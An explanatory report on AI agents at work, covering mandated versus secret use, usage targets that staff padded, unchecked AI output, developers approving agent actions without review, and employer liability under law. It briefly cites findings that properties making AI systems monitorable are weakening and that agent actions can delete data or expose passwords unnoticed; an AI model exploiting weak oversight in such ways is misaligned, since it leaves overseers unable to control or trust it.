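Workers who are required to use a system sometimes object to it openly and sometimes quietly avoid it. Amazon's engineers kept asking for coding tools other than the one the company preferred until it gave in. The night-shift operators whom Bainbridge described switched their plant to manual control when managers were away, which avoided the automation without telling anyone what was wrong with it. Postmasters reported Horizon's errors, but the Post Office denied the errors for years. Whether workers report problems therefore depends on how the organization responds as well as on their courage, because people who see complaints ignored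 or punished have little reason to make more.

In the study of Team Agent, people who felt that the agent had been imposed on them were less tolerant of its mistakes. This might lead them to complain more, or to ignore the agent and its errors. The interviews recorded how people felt, but not how many mistakes they reported.

Employers can easily misread the number of error reports. A department that reports no errors may have a reliable agent, staff who don't check its work, or staff who are afraid to report them. If a firm makes reporting easier, the number of reports should rise at first even if the agent stays the same. A manager who treated that rise as a failure would discourage further reporting.

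A firm could promise not to punish workers who report a mistake by an agent they had kept secret. This would give the clerk a reason to come forward while the money was still recoverable. It would also weaken the ban on secret agents, so the firm might limit the promise to people who report quickly.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers comparing how well people notice failures under each route need to know about the failures that nobody noticed. The most direct method is to plant failures deliberately. A firm could add invoices with known faults to an agent's work, while protecting the real payments, and record who caught each fault, how long it took and whether they told anyone.

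Researchers could randomly assign some teams to choose whether to use an agent and others to be required to use it. Within each group, they could vary whether managers see individual records. This would separate the effect of choice or requirement from the effect of visibility that Almog found. Researchers couldn't reasonably tell staff to break the rules, so the closest they could get to shadow use would be a permitted agent whose records stay private.

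Outside an experiment, two independent lists of errors can give a rough estimate of how many errors neither list contains:

estimated total = (errors on list A × errors on list B) ÷ errors on both lists

Suppose staff anonymously list 40 errors by their agents, customers complain about 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the lists contain 58 different errors, so about 42 are on neither list. The estimate assumes that staff are no more likely to list the errors customers complain about than other errors. Large errors probably appear on both lists, in which case the true total is higher than 100.

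Researchers also need to know how many hidden agents there are. Canale and Soulis propose informing and consulting staff, then running Agent Detector on a pilot group for a few weeks without showing notices, and reporting only total counts. The pilot would show how common hidden agents are and how often the program raises false alarms on real computers. To learn how often those agents fail unnoticed, researchers would also need the number of tasks the agents handled and an independent check of the results.

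## Whether people still check the work

Independently checking an agent's results is expensive, so firms will often rely on the person who delegated the task to check them. How carefully that person checks could depend on whether they chose the agent or were required to use it. A clerk who chose an agent might trust it too much, while one who was required to use it might distrust it and check more, resent it and check less, or assume that the employer has already tested it. Usage targets add another pressure, because they count delegated tasks whether or not anyone checks the results.

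Most of the evidence on these possibilities concerns chatbots, and little of it measures checking directly.

### A target of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More*, by Jie Gong and four colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, is the most detailed study of required use. It draws on the full text and time of every query that staff at a large medical-device company in China sent to the company's internal AI assistant. These records show how people met a usage target as well as how many did.

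The company opened the assistant to its non-production staff on 1 March 2025. The assistant runs on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which the company adapted to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Staff type questions and get written answers. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But only 14.8% of staff had sent it any queries by the end of the month.

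On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a warning the first time. Those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Many people then tried the assistant for the first time. The share who had ever used it reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June, so about two in five had still never used it after three months of a requirement backed by fines.

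Employees who complied mostly aimed for the required 200 queries. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. They also put off many queries until the end of the month, when each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half. Overall, 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

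The 31% is probably a low estimate of how much people padded their totals. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same employee had sent earlier that month, so they missed repeats with even one word changed. They used a language model to classify whether each query related to the employee's job, and its classifications agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. But this didn't measure whether the employee needed the answer, so a salesperson who asked about a product they knew by heart would count as doing useful work. However, some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, although repetition was concentrated near the monthly deadline.

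#### The cut to 100

Branches complained that 200 queries took too long, and in July headquarters halved the target. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

This confusion created something close to an experiment. Gong and colleagues compared how much each employee's use changed when their branch switched with how much use changed over the same period in branches that had not switched. Suppose average use fell from 110 queries to 70 in the branches that switched and from 110 to 100 in the others. The drop of 10 in the other branches would reflect something that affected everyone, such as a holiday, so the lower target would explain 30 of the 40 queries lost in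 the branches that switched.

The method assumes that both groups of branches would have changed in the same way if none had switched. This is reasonable because the groups had similar staff and similar trends beforehand, but local managers chose when each branch switched, so the timing was not random.

| Outcome, per employee per month | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer, a 30% drop |
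| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other queries | 2.7 fewer, not statistically significant |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher |

Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, while queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month.

The small change in useful queries is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 12 fewer to about 6 more. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to have its own underlying trend, the estimated drop grew and became marginally significant. The lower target may therefore have reduced useful queries somewhat, though by far less than it reduced padding.

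The sales result covers more than 500 people in eight branches, and it held up when Gong and colleagues left out each branch in turn. But it is hard to explain, because at two minutes each, avoiding 29 pointless queries a month would save only about an hour, which hardly seems enough to raise sales by 7%. The rush at the end of the month may have hurt sales more than its length suggests by taking time away from sales work. The data can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as better use of the assistant.

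This study measured how much people used an assistant. It did not cover agents, and it did not measure whether anyone read or checked the assistant's answers. It also can't establish what effect the original target had, because headquarters imposed it on every branch at the same time.

Its relevance to checking is therefore indirect. Staff who ask a question only so that it counts toward a usage target have no reason to check the answer. Meeting the target also takes time they could have spent checking, and they get no reward for checking. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker in that position checks only as much as suits them, which can mean no checking.

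### Low-quality work that reaches colleagues

When people pass on AI output without checking or correcting it, they waste other people's time. BetterUp, a training and coaching company (Fortune, 2025), and the Stanford Social Media Lab call such output "workslop". BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines it as AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to advance a task. For example, if the clerk asks a chatbot why a supplier's payment is missing and forwards its polished but empty explanation to the purchasing manager, the manager then has to find out what happened.

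The main survey covered 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% could recall a specific case of workslop that had affected their work, and 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. One in ten said this of at least half of it. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports similar results in Canada, with surveys up to March 2026 covering nearly 2,300 people in the US, Canada and the UK.

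People who admit to sending poor work must know it was poor. Some may have realised this later, but others presumably saw the faults and sent it anyway. Better tools for spotting errors wouldn't help in those cases. When asked why they sent poor work, respondents mostly said they had too much to do.

#### Whether mandates are to blame

Niederhoffer and colleagues call workslop a failure of management. They argue that blanket mandates to use AI lead people to use it for show, and Fortune made a similar connection in September 2025. In the survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. One company president complained that the only guidance was to "use it everywhere every day".

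The explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't test it because the article doesn't give separate rates of workslop for staff who had to use AI and staff who didn't. Vague encouragement to use AI is also different from a requirement, and overworked staff might send poor AI output whether or not anyone had told them to use AI.

Niederhoffer and colleagues report that workslop was 61% lower where people trusted their team, and that people who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create it. These are correlations, and people who do careful work may find it easier to trust their team.

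BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the findings. Robichaux is its chief executive and Niederhoffer its chief scientist, and the company's fact sheet ends by offering its platform as the remedy. BetterUp's pages also give different sizes for the September sample, which is 1,004 in *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*.

Some recipients may also judge work more harshly because they suspect that AI wrote it. Reif and colleagues found in experiments that people think less of coworkers who use AI. Senders' admissions about their own work are better evidence than recipients' reports, because senders have little reason to exaggerate.

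### Trusting a tool because the company supplied it

Staff may also check less because they assume their employer has already done the checking. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced an AI search tool for human resources (HR) questions. The tool composes answers from the company's HR documents and links to its sources. The old search system remained available, so staff did not have to use the new tool.

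The researchers surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten people, including some who worked on the tool. Of those surveyed, 13 said they never or rarely opened the sources given with the AI's answers. One interviewee thought that people at the company "innately trust things internally" and expect a company system to give the correct answer. Another, who was responsible for AI products, described the company's message to users as "You can use AI, but the risk is on you" and wondered how to get people to use the tool on those terms.

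Staff therefore got two conflicting messages. The company's approval gave them a reason not to check, while the warning made checking their own responsibility.

With 25 respondents from a workforce of 300,000, the study is too small to show how many people responded to the first message. The interviewee who mentioned trust was also describing colleagues. People who skip the sources may also check in other ways. The interviewee responsible for AI products said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer." Some people compared the answer with the old system or asked a colleague or the HR department, especially when a question was complex or a mistake could have serious consequences.

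#### Warnings

Telling staff that the risk is theirs probably does little to make them check the AI's work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

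Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and it helped them find errors in three different kinds of task. A clerk would therefore probably learn more from "this agent often misreads credit notes" than from "check everything". Links to sources also helped, because they make an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources could do harm, because they made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

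Blanchard and colleagues also looked for evidence that people check an AI system's work less when an organisation endorses the system. They found few direct studies, none of them conclusive. Employees may well trust an agent more because their employer approved it, but nobody has shown how much more, or whether requiring them to use it would increase that trust further.

### What developers check

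Checking an agent's work can include approving its actions before seeing the results, as well as reading its answers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about reviewing the code an agent had written and about approving actions the agent proposed along the way, such as running a command or reading a file. Such actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

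Of the 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of those 105 often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, so "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet. For individual types, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. A quick approval can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless, but it is harder to defend for passwords, where 21% is a large share.

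Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when agents asked for approval, and they used no more safeguards than other developers.

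Developers who inspected diffs (displays of which lines of code have changed) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A payment agent could similarly show the clerk the supplier's old and new bank details side by side.

#### More to check

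Developers may check less than they would like because agents produce so much code. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents generate. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) found signs that checking was already taking up more of the job before agents became common. It surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. 82% reported spending less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, and their work shifted modestly from creating code to verifying it. The share of the work that people check can still fall when they spend more of their day checking.

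Both studies rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues also recruited through social media, referrals and an online panel, and discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, many because respondents finished too quickly. The percentages may not hold for developers in general, and are even less likely to hold for clerks, who usually have no automated tests to catch what they miss.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

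Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

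Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people oversee the agent, from reviewing every action to letting it work and stepping in when needed. If so, automatic approval does not necessarily mean neglect, and a manager who counted only approvals would underestimate how much oversight there was.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. People who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approvals off they have to interrupt instead, so part of the increase could come from the change in settings. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and those who had bad results may have left. The records also don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption.

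Interrupting also works only if someone is watching at the right moment, and the longest turns are becoming harder to watch. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which exceeds the half-hour limit on close attention that Bainbridge described. Software that monitors agents may not fully make up for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

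#### Chosen or required agents

Neither the survey nor Anthropic's data distinguishes between agents people chose and agents their employers required. About a third of the developers in the survey answered as freelancers or independents, who presumably choose their own tools. Comparing them with employees would be a start, but the two groups also differ in their work and in who reviews it.

One developer in the survey complained that an AI tool created more work than it saved and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were also somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Pressure to keep up with others can exist without any rule from an employer.

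Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change in Anthropic's records may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences, as Anthropic notes in a passage that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. If an employer chose the settings for everyone, the approval rate would reflect company policy and be a poor measure of how much staff trusted the agent.

### An experiment on required use

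There appears to be no randomised comparison of required and voluntary use of AI at work, whether with agents or chatbots. The closest experiments varied something else. Almog varied whether an evaluator could see how much people relied on AI. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) varied how much checking 196 students had to do when they received AI suggestions on their writing. One group had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions and write a brief reason, another had to decide on each one without giving reasons, and a third could accept or reject all the suggestions at once.

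The test with planted faults could also show whether people check an agent's work less carefully when they have to use it. But comparing users who had a choice with users who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups would include different kinds of people.

Suppose 15% of clerks are keen on the agent, similar to the share who tried the Chinese company's assistant voluntarily. Keen clerks check 70% of the agent's work and reluctant ones check 40%, whether or not they have to use it. In a group where use is voluntary and only keen clerks choose it, users will check 70% of its work. In a group where everyone has to use it, the average will be 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 40%, or about 45%. Requiring the agent would seem to make people much less careful, even though each clerk would check the same share of its work either way.

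#### Asking first, then assigning

The researchers could solve this by first asking all the clerks whether they want to use the agent, then randomly assigning each clerk to a group. This would create four kinds of clerk.

| Answer before assignment | Free to choose | Required to use the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the agent | Uses it by choice | Uses it, and would have anyway |
| Doesn't want it | Mostly works by hand | Uses it reluctantly |

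Comparing the two kinds of clerk in the top row would show whether a requirement changes how carefully people check an agent they wanted anyway. Comparing the two in the bottom row would show what happens when a firm moves reluctant staff from manual work to an agent. To judge whether the requirement was worthwhile overall, the firm would compare the total number of faulty payments that got through in each column, including payments clerks handled by hand.

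The researchers should also measure more than the final result. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer might be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). For each planted fault, the researchers could ask the clerk how confident they were, and record whether they opened the original invoice and whether they approved the payment. A clerk who opens the invoice but misses the fault may need training, while one who never opens it may need more time or a better reason to look.

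The researchers could also require half the clerks in each group to write a short reason for every approval, as some of the students did. If this removed any difference between required and voluntary use, it would support the view that a firm's rules and incentives for checking matter more than who initiated the agent's use. Clerks might paste in the same sentence every time, but the researchers would be able to see that.

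#### How large and how long

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose keen clerks catch 60% of planted faults when they have a choice and 50% when they don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about this many faults in each group:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The number 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that every fault is an independent test, but a careful clerk will tend to catch several. If each clerk receives ten faults and the correlation between one clerk's results is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many faults, or about 1,080 faults and 108 keen clerks in each group. If only 15% of clerks are keen, each group needs about 720 clerks in total. The building-supplies firm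 is far too small, so the experiment would need a large employer or several firms working together.

Planted faults should be rare. If clerks found one every morning, they would probably stay more alert than usual, and both groups would look more careful than they really are. Ten faults over six months would be more realistic than ten in a week. A longer trial would also show whether clerks in either group became less careful as they got used to the agent.

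The firm would need to tell staff in advance that it might plant faults, and promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. Clerks in different groups would also need to work in separate teams, because people who could choose might influence colleagues who couldn't. Assigning whole teams to each group would again increase the number of clerks needed, because people in a team tend to work alike.

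A company that has already decided to require an agent could run a simpler version by choosing at random which branches start first. The branches still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and every branch would eventually get the same rule. The Chinese company introduced its target everywhere on the same day. If it had started with a random half of its branches and added the rest two months later, it could have measured how the target affected people's work before threatening everyone with a fine.

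## Who is held responsible

An agent can make a mistake that nobody catches and that costs a customer money. The customer will want to know who is legally liable for the loss. The firm has to decide whether to discipline the worker. Colleagues, journalists and the public may also argue about who deserves the blame, and they may not agree with the court or the firm.

These kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. How the agent came to be used at work usually matters more for discipline than for liability to outsiders.

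### Liability for what employees do

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. One justification is that the employer profits from the work and can insure against its risks. The employee usually remains liable too, but an injured customer will normally sue the employer, which can better afford to pay.

The rule covers only acts within the "scope of employment". Each US state has its own law on this, but judges often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. The third Restatement of Agency covers the law on people who act for others. Under section 7.07, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or when their conduct is subject to the employer's control (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). They act outside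 it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be an employee or commit a legal wrong itself.

An employer therefore doesn't escape liability just because an employee broke a company rule. A clerk who uses a banned agent to price an order is still pricing it for the firm. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. English judges similarly held the company liable because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. If a written rule were enough to avoid liability, employers would have less reason to enforce it.

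California's test is also broad. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025), a standard jury instruction, conduct is within the scope of employment if it is reasonably related to the employee's kind of work or reasonably foreseeable given the employer's business. Unapproved AI use is so common that a firm would struggle to argue it was unforeseeable.

#### The Morrison Supermarkets ruling

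Employers are not liable for everything employees do with the access they are given. A senior auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons had access to payroll data for his work. In November 2013 he copied it to a personal USB stick, and two months later he put it on a file-sharing website. He later sent it to newspapers. According to the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020), he had a grudge against the company and received an eight-year prison sentence. More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

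The Court of Appeal found for the employees, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, as Law & Religion UK's *The limits of vicarious liability* (2020) reports. The judges asked whether the disclosure was so closely connected with the auditor's authorised work that they could fairly treat it as part of that work. They decided it wasn't, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The fact that his job gave him the opportunity to leak the data was not enough to make Morrisons liable.

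The Restatement puts more weight on whether the employee meant to serve the employer, while the English test is how closely the wrong was connected to the job, so they can lead to different results. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant's assault on a customer, which hardly served the company. *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, a note by the barristers' chambers 12KBW, describes the 2020 ruling as clearing up misunderstandings of the 2016 decision.

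For a clerk who secretly uses an agent to finish work faster, the two tests probably give the same result, because the clerk is trying to do the firm's work and has no grudge. Thakerar (2020), a lawyer who wrote about the Morrison ruling when it came out, argued that it had not made employers less likely to be liable for acts in the course of employment. In Thakerar's view, employers who had not "suffered at the hands of a vindictive employee" would probably still pay for data breaches by their staff.

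An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising someone, which section 7.05 of the Restatement covers. The open casebook publisher H2O gives the example of a pizza company that knows its driver likes to drive blindfolded. A firm that knew its clerks were running private AI agents on customer accounts and did nothing would be in a similar position.

### A customer gets the wrong figures

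Suppose a builder asks the building-supplies firm to price the materials for a job. The clerk's unapproved agent leaves out the timber and e-mails the builder a total of £40,000 instead of £52,000. The clerk never looks at the e-mail. The builder relies on the figure to bid for a fixed-price contract, wins it, and then learns the real price.

The builder could argue that the firm agreed to sell the materials for £40,000. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a person has apparent authority if something the employer did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the person is authorised to act for the employer. If the firm gave the clerk a work e-mail account and normally let the clerk quote prices, the builder had good reason to trust the quote. A private ban on agents wouldn't change this, because the builder didn't know about it. The firm's best defence would be that the missing timber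 was so obvious that the builder should have noticed it.

If the e-mail was only an estimate, the builder could instead claim that the clerk was careless. The builder would have to show that the clerk owed a duty to take care over the figures, which is harder to show for lost money than for an injury. Sending figures that nobody had read would be good evidence of carelessness. Pricing orders is part of the clerk's job, so the firm would probably be vicariously liable under both the Restatement and the English test.

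The result could be different if the clerk had told the agent to send false figures in order to ruin the firm. That would resemble the Morrison case, and a firm in England could argue that it wasn't vicariously liable. In the US, the Restatement would also favour the firm on this claim. But the builder might still be able to rely on the clerk's apparent authority.

#### If the firm had required the agent

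If the firm itself had introduced the same agent and set it to answer all price requests automatically, the builder's argument about the agreed price would be at least as strong, because the firm would have set up the system that sent the quote.

The claim of carelessness would be different because the clerk may have done nothing wrong, and the firm can be vicariously liable only if an employee committed a wrong. The builder would have to show that the firm itself was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent. The main evidence could then be the firm's test records, whereas in the unapproved version the dispute would be about what the clerk did.

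| Question | Unapproved agent | Required agent |
|---|---|---|
| Could the firm have to compensate the builder? | Yes, for the quote or for the clerk's carelessness | Yes, for the quote or for its own carelessness |
| Could the clerk be personally liable? | Yes, if careless | Less likely, unless the clerk skipped a check |
| Could the firm discipline the clerk? | Yes, for breaking the rule and for the error | It would have a weaker case if the clerk followed the process |

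The firm might also try to recover its loss from the clerk. English law has allowed this since *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), in which an insurer used an employer's right to recover money from a careless lorry driver. Such claims are rare. California generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur while doing their jobs. The clerk's exposure depends on the place as well as the route, but the builder's claim against the firm looks similar in both versions.

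### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a tribunal case about a company's own chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused the refund.

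Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that Air Canada had been careless and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

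The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave advice, and no employee passed it on. The case is still useful because Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as a separate party, and an employer could make a similar argument about an agent that acted unexpectedly. The argument would probably fail for the same reason.

The tribunal did not have to consider a tool that an employee had chosen. If an Air Canada employee had copied the same wrong answer from a private chatbot into an e-mail to Moffatt, the ordinary rules on apparent authority and vicarious liability would have applied, because the employee would have been answering a customer's question. They would have applied even if the airline had argued that it never adopted the tool.

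### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have repeatedly filed court documents that cite cases invented by AI. Judges can penalise those lawyers directly, so the rulings show how courts divide responsibility between individuals and their firms. The four US cases below involved chatbots or research tools rather than agents.

| Case | Who chose the tool | Whom the court penalised |
|---|---|---|
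| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | A lawyer used the public version of ChatGPT | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 jointly |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, 2025 | The firm, Morgan & Morgan, supplied its own AI platform | Three lawyers, $5,000 in total |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, 2025 | A lawyer used several tools, including Google Gemini | Two firms, about $31,100 jointly |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, 2025 | A lawyer used ChatGPT against the policy of the firm, Butler Snow | Three lawyers, whom the judge reprimanded and removed from the case |

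The judge held the Wyoming lawyers responsible even though their firm had supplied the tool. One of them had used it to add cases to a document, and the other two had signed the document without checking. The fines were $3,000 for the first lawyer and $1,000 for each of the others. US court rules make lawyers who sign a document responsible for making reasonable enquiries first, whatever tool they or their firm chose.

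In Alabama, the firm's policy helped it. The judge found that Butler Snow had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and did not penalise the firm. This is consistent with the principle that an employee's breach of company policy doesn't free the employer from liability. The judge was punishing misconduct, so the firm's own behaviour mattered. If a client had sued for money lost because of the invented cases, the firm could still have been vicariously liable.

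Supplying the tool also doesn't determine whether a firm is fined. The New York firm was fined over a tool that its lawyer had found independently, while the Wyoming judge fined only individuals for using a tool that the firm had built. Four cases are too few to reveal a pattern, and the judges used different legal powers. But the cases do show that a person with a professional duty to check can't pass that duty to an employer or a machine. Most office workers have no such duty to a court, so the comparison with the clerk is limited.

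### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, unlike compensation rules, which apply after someone has suffered a loss. It divides most of these duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity.

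Three articles matter most for oversight at work.

| Article | Whose duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take steps to give staff who use AI enough knowledge of it |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |

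Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary training, support and authority. A clerk who approves an agent's decisions but has no authority to reject them would not meet that standard.

The stricter duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk uses. These probably include an agent that ranks job applicants, allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or decides whether a person gets a loan, but probably not one that matches invoices or prices timber. Much of the office work that people delegate to agents therefore falls outside these duties.

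Article 4 began to apply in February 2025. The European Commission later proposed to replace it with a duty on governments and itself to encourage AI literacy, so employers should check the wording after the 2026 amendments. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for most of the listed high-risk uses is now 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The human oversight duties for the listed uses did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, describes the Act as already applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

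Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticises the amendments as "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay those demands. People who want stronger oversight could criticise the delay for the opposite reason. Until the deadline, an employer can use a high-risk agent without meeting the Act's detailed oversight rules, though other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

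#### When a worker acts without permission

Suppose a human resources officer secretly uses a private agent to rank job applicants. This isn't a personal activity, so someone should count as the deployer. It could be the officer, who made all the decisions, or the employer, whose applicants the agent ranked.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain that having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. An employer that provides an agent clearly fits this description, even if an employee types the requests, but an employer that has never heard of the agent fits it less well. In its published answers on Article 4, the Commission says that companies whose employees use ChatGPT for tasks such as translation should inform those employees about its risks, but it doesn't distinguish approved from unapproved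 use. Neither document settles who counts as the deployer when an employee uses an agent without the employer's knowledge.

There are good arguments for treating either the officer or the employer as the deployer. If the officer were the deployer, an employer might avoid its duties by not asking what staff use, and an individual would have to meet duties written mainly for organisations. But an employer can't assign someone to oversee a system it doesn't know about. The case for treating the employer as the deployer is strongest if it knew about the agent, benefited from the rankings and let the officer continue.

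The officer's choice could create further duties. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers who repurpose another company's AI system for a high-risk use take on the duties of a provider. A general-purpose agent that its maker never intended for recruitment could become a high-risk system when someone uses it to rank applicants. If the employer counts as the deployer, one worker's unapproved experiment might give the employer duties that normally fall on the company that sells the software.

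### Proposed liability rules in the United States

A customer might also want compensation from the company that made the agent. Three members of the US House of Representatives are proposing the SAFE AI Act to make this easier. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December (press release of that date, Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

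The liability rule is separate from the fines that the sponsors emphasised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Unlike a fine, which punishes a developer, liability can compensate an injured person. As described, the rule depends on what the model did, so it wouldn't matter whether a clerk or an employer had introduced the agent. It might help a company whose files an agent deleted without being told to. It is less clear that it would help the builder, because a wrong price in an e-mail may not count as an action against a third party.

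Other proposals would also place duties on deployers. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Under another bill, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the developer's share of the damages (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

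Under rules like these, how an agent came into the workplace would matter more if courts had to decide whether the worker or the employer was the deployer. A firm could have to pay for a bankrupt developer's faults because a clerk had chosen that developer's product. None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft whose wording may change.

### Discipline inside the firm

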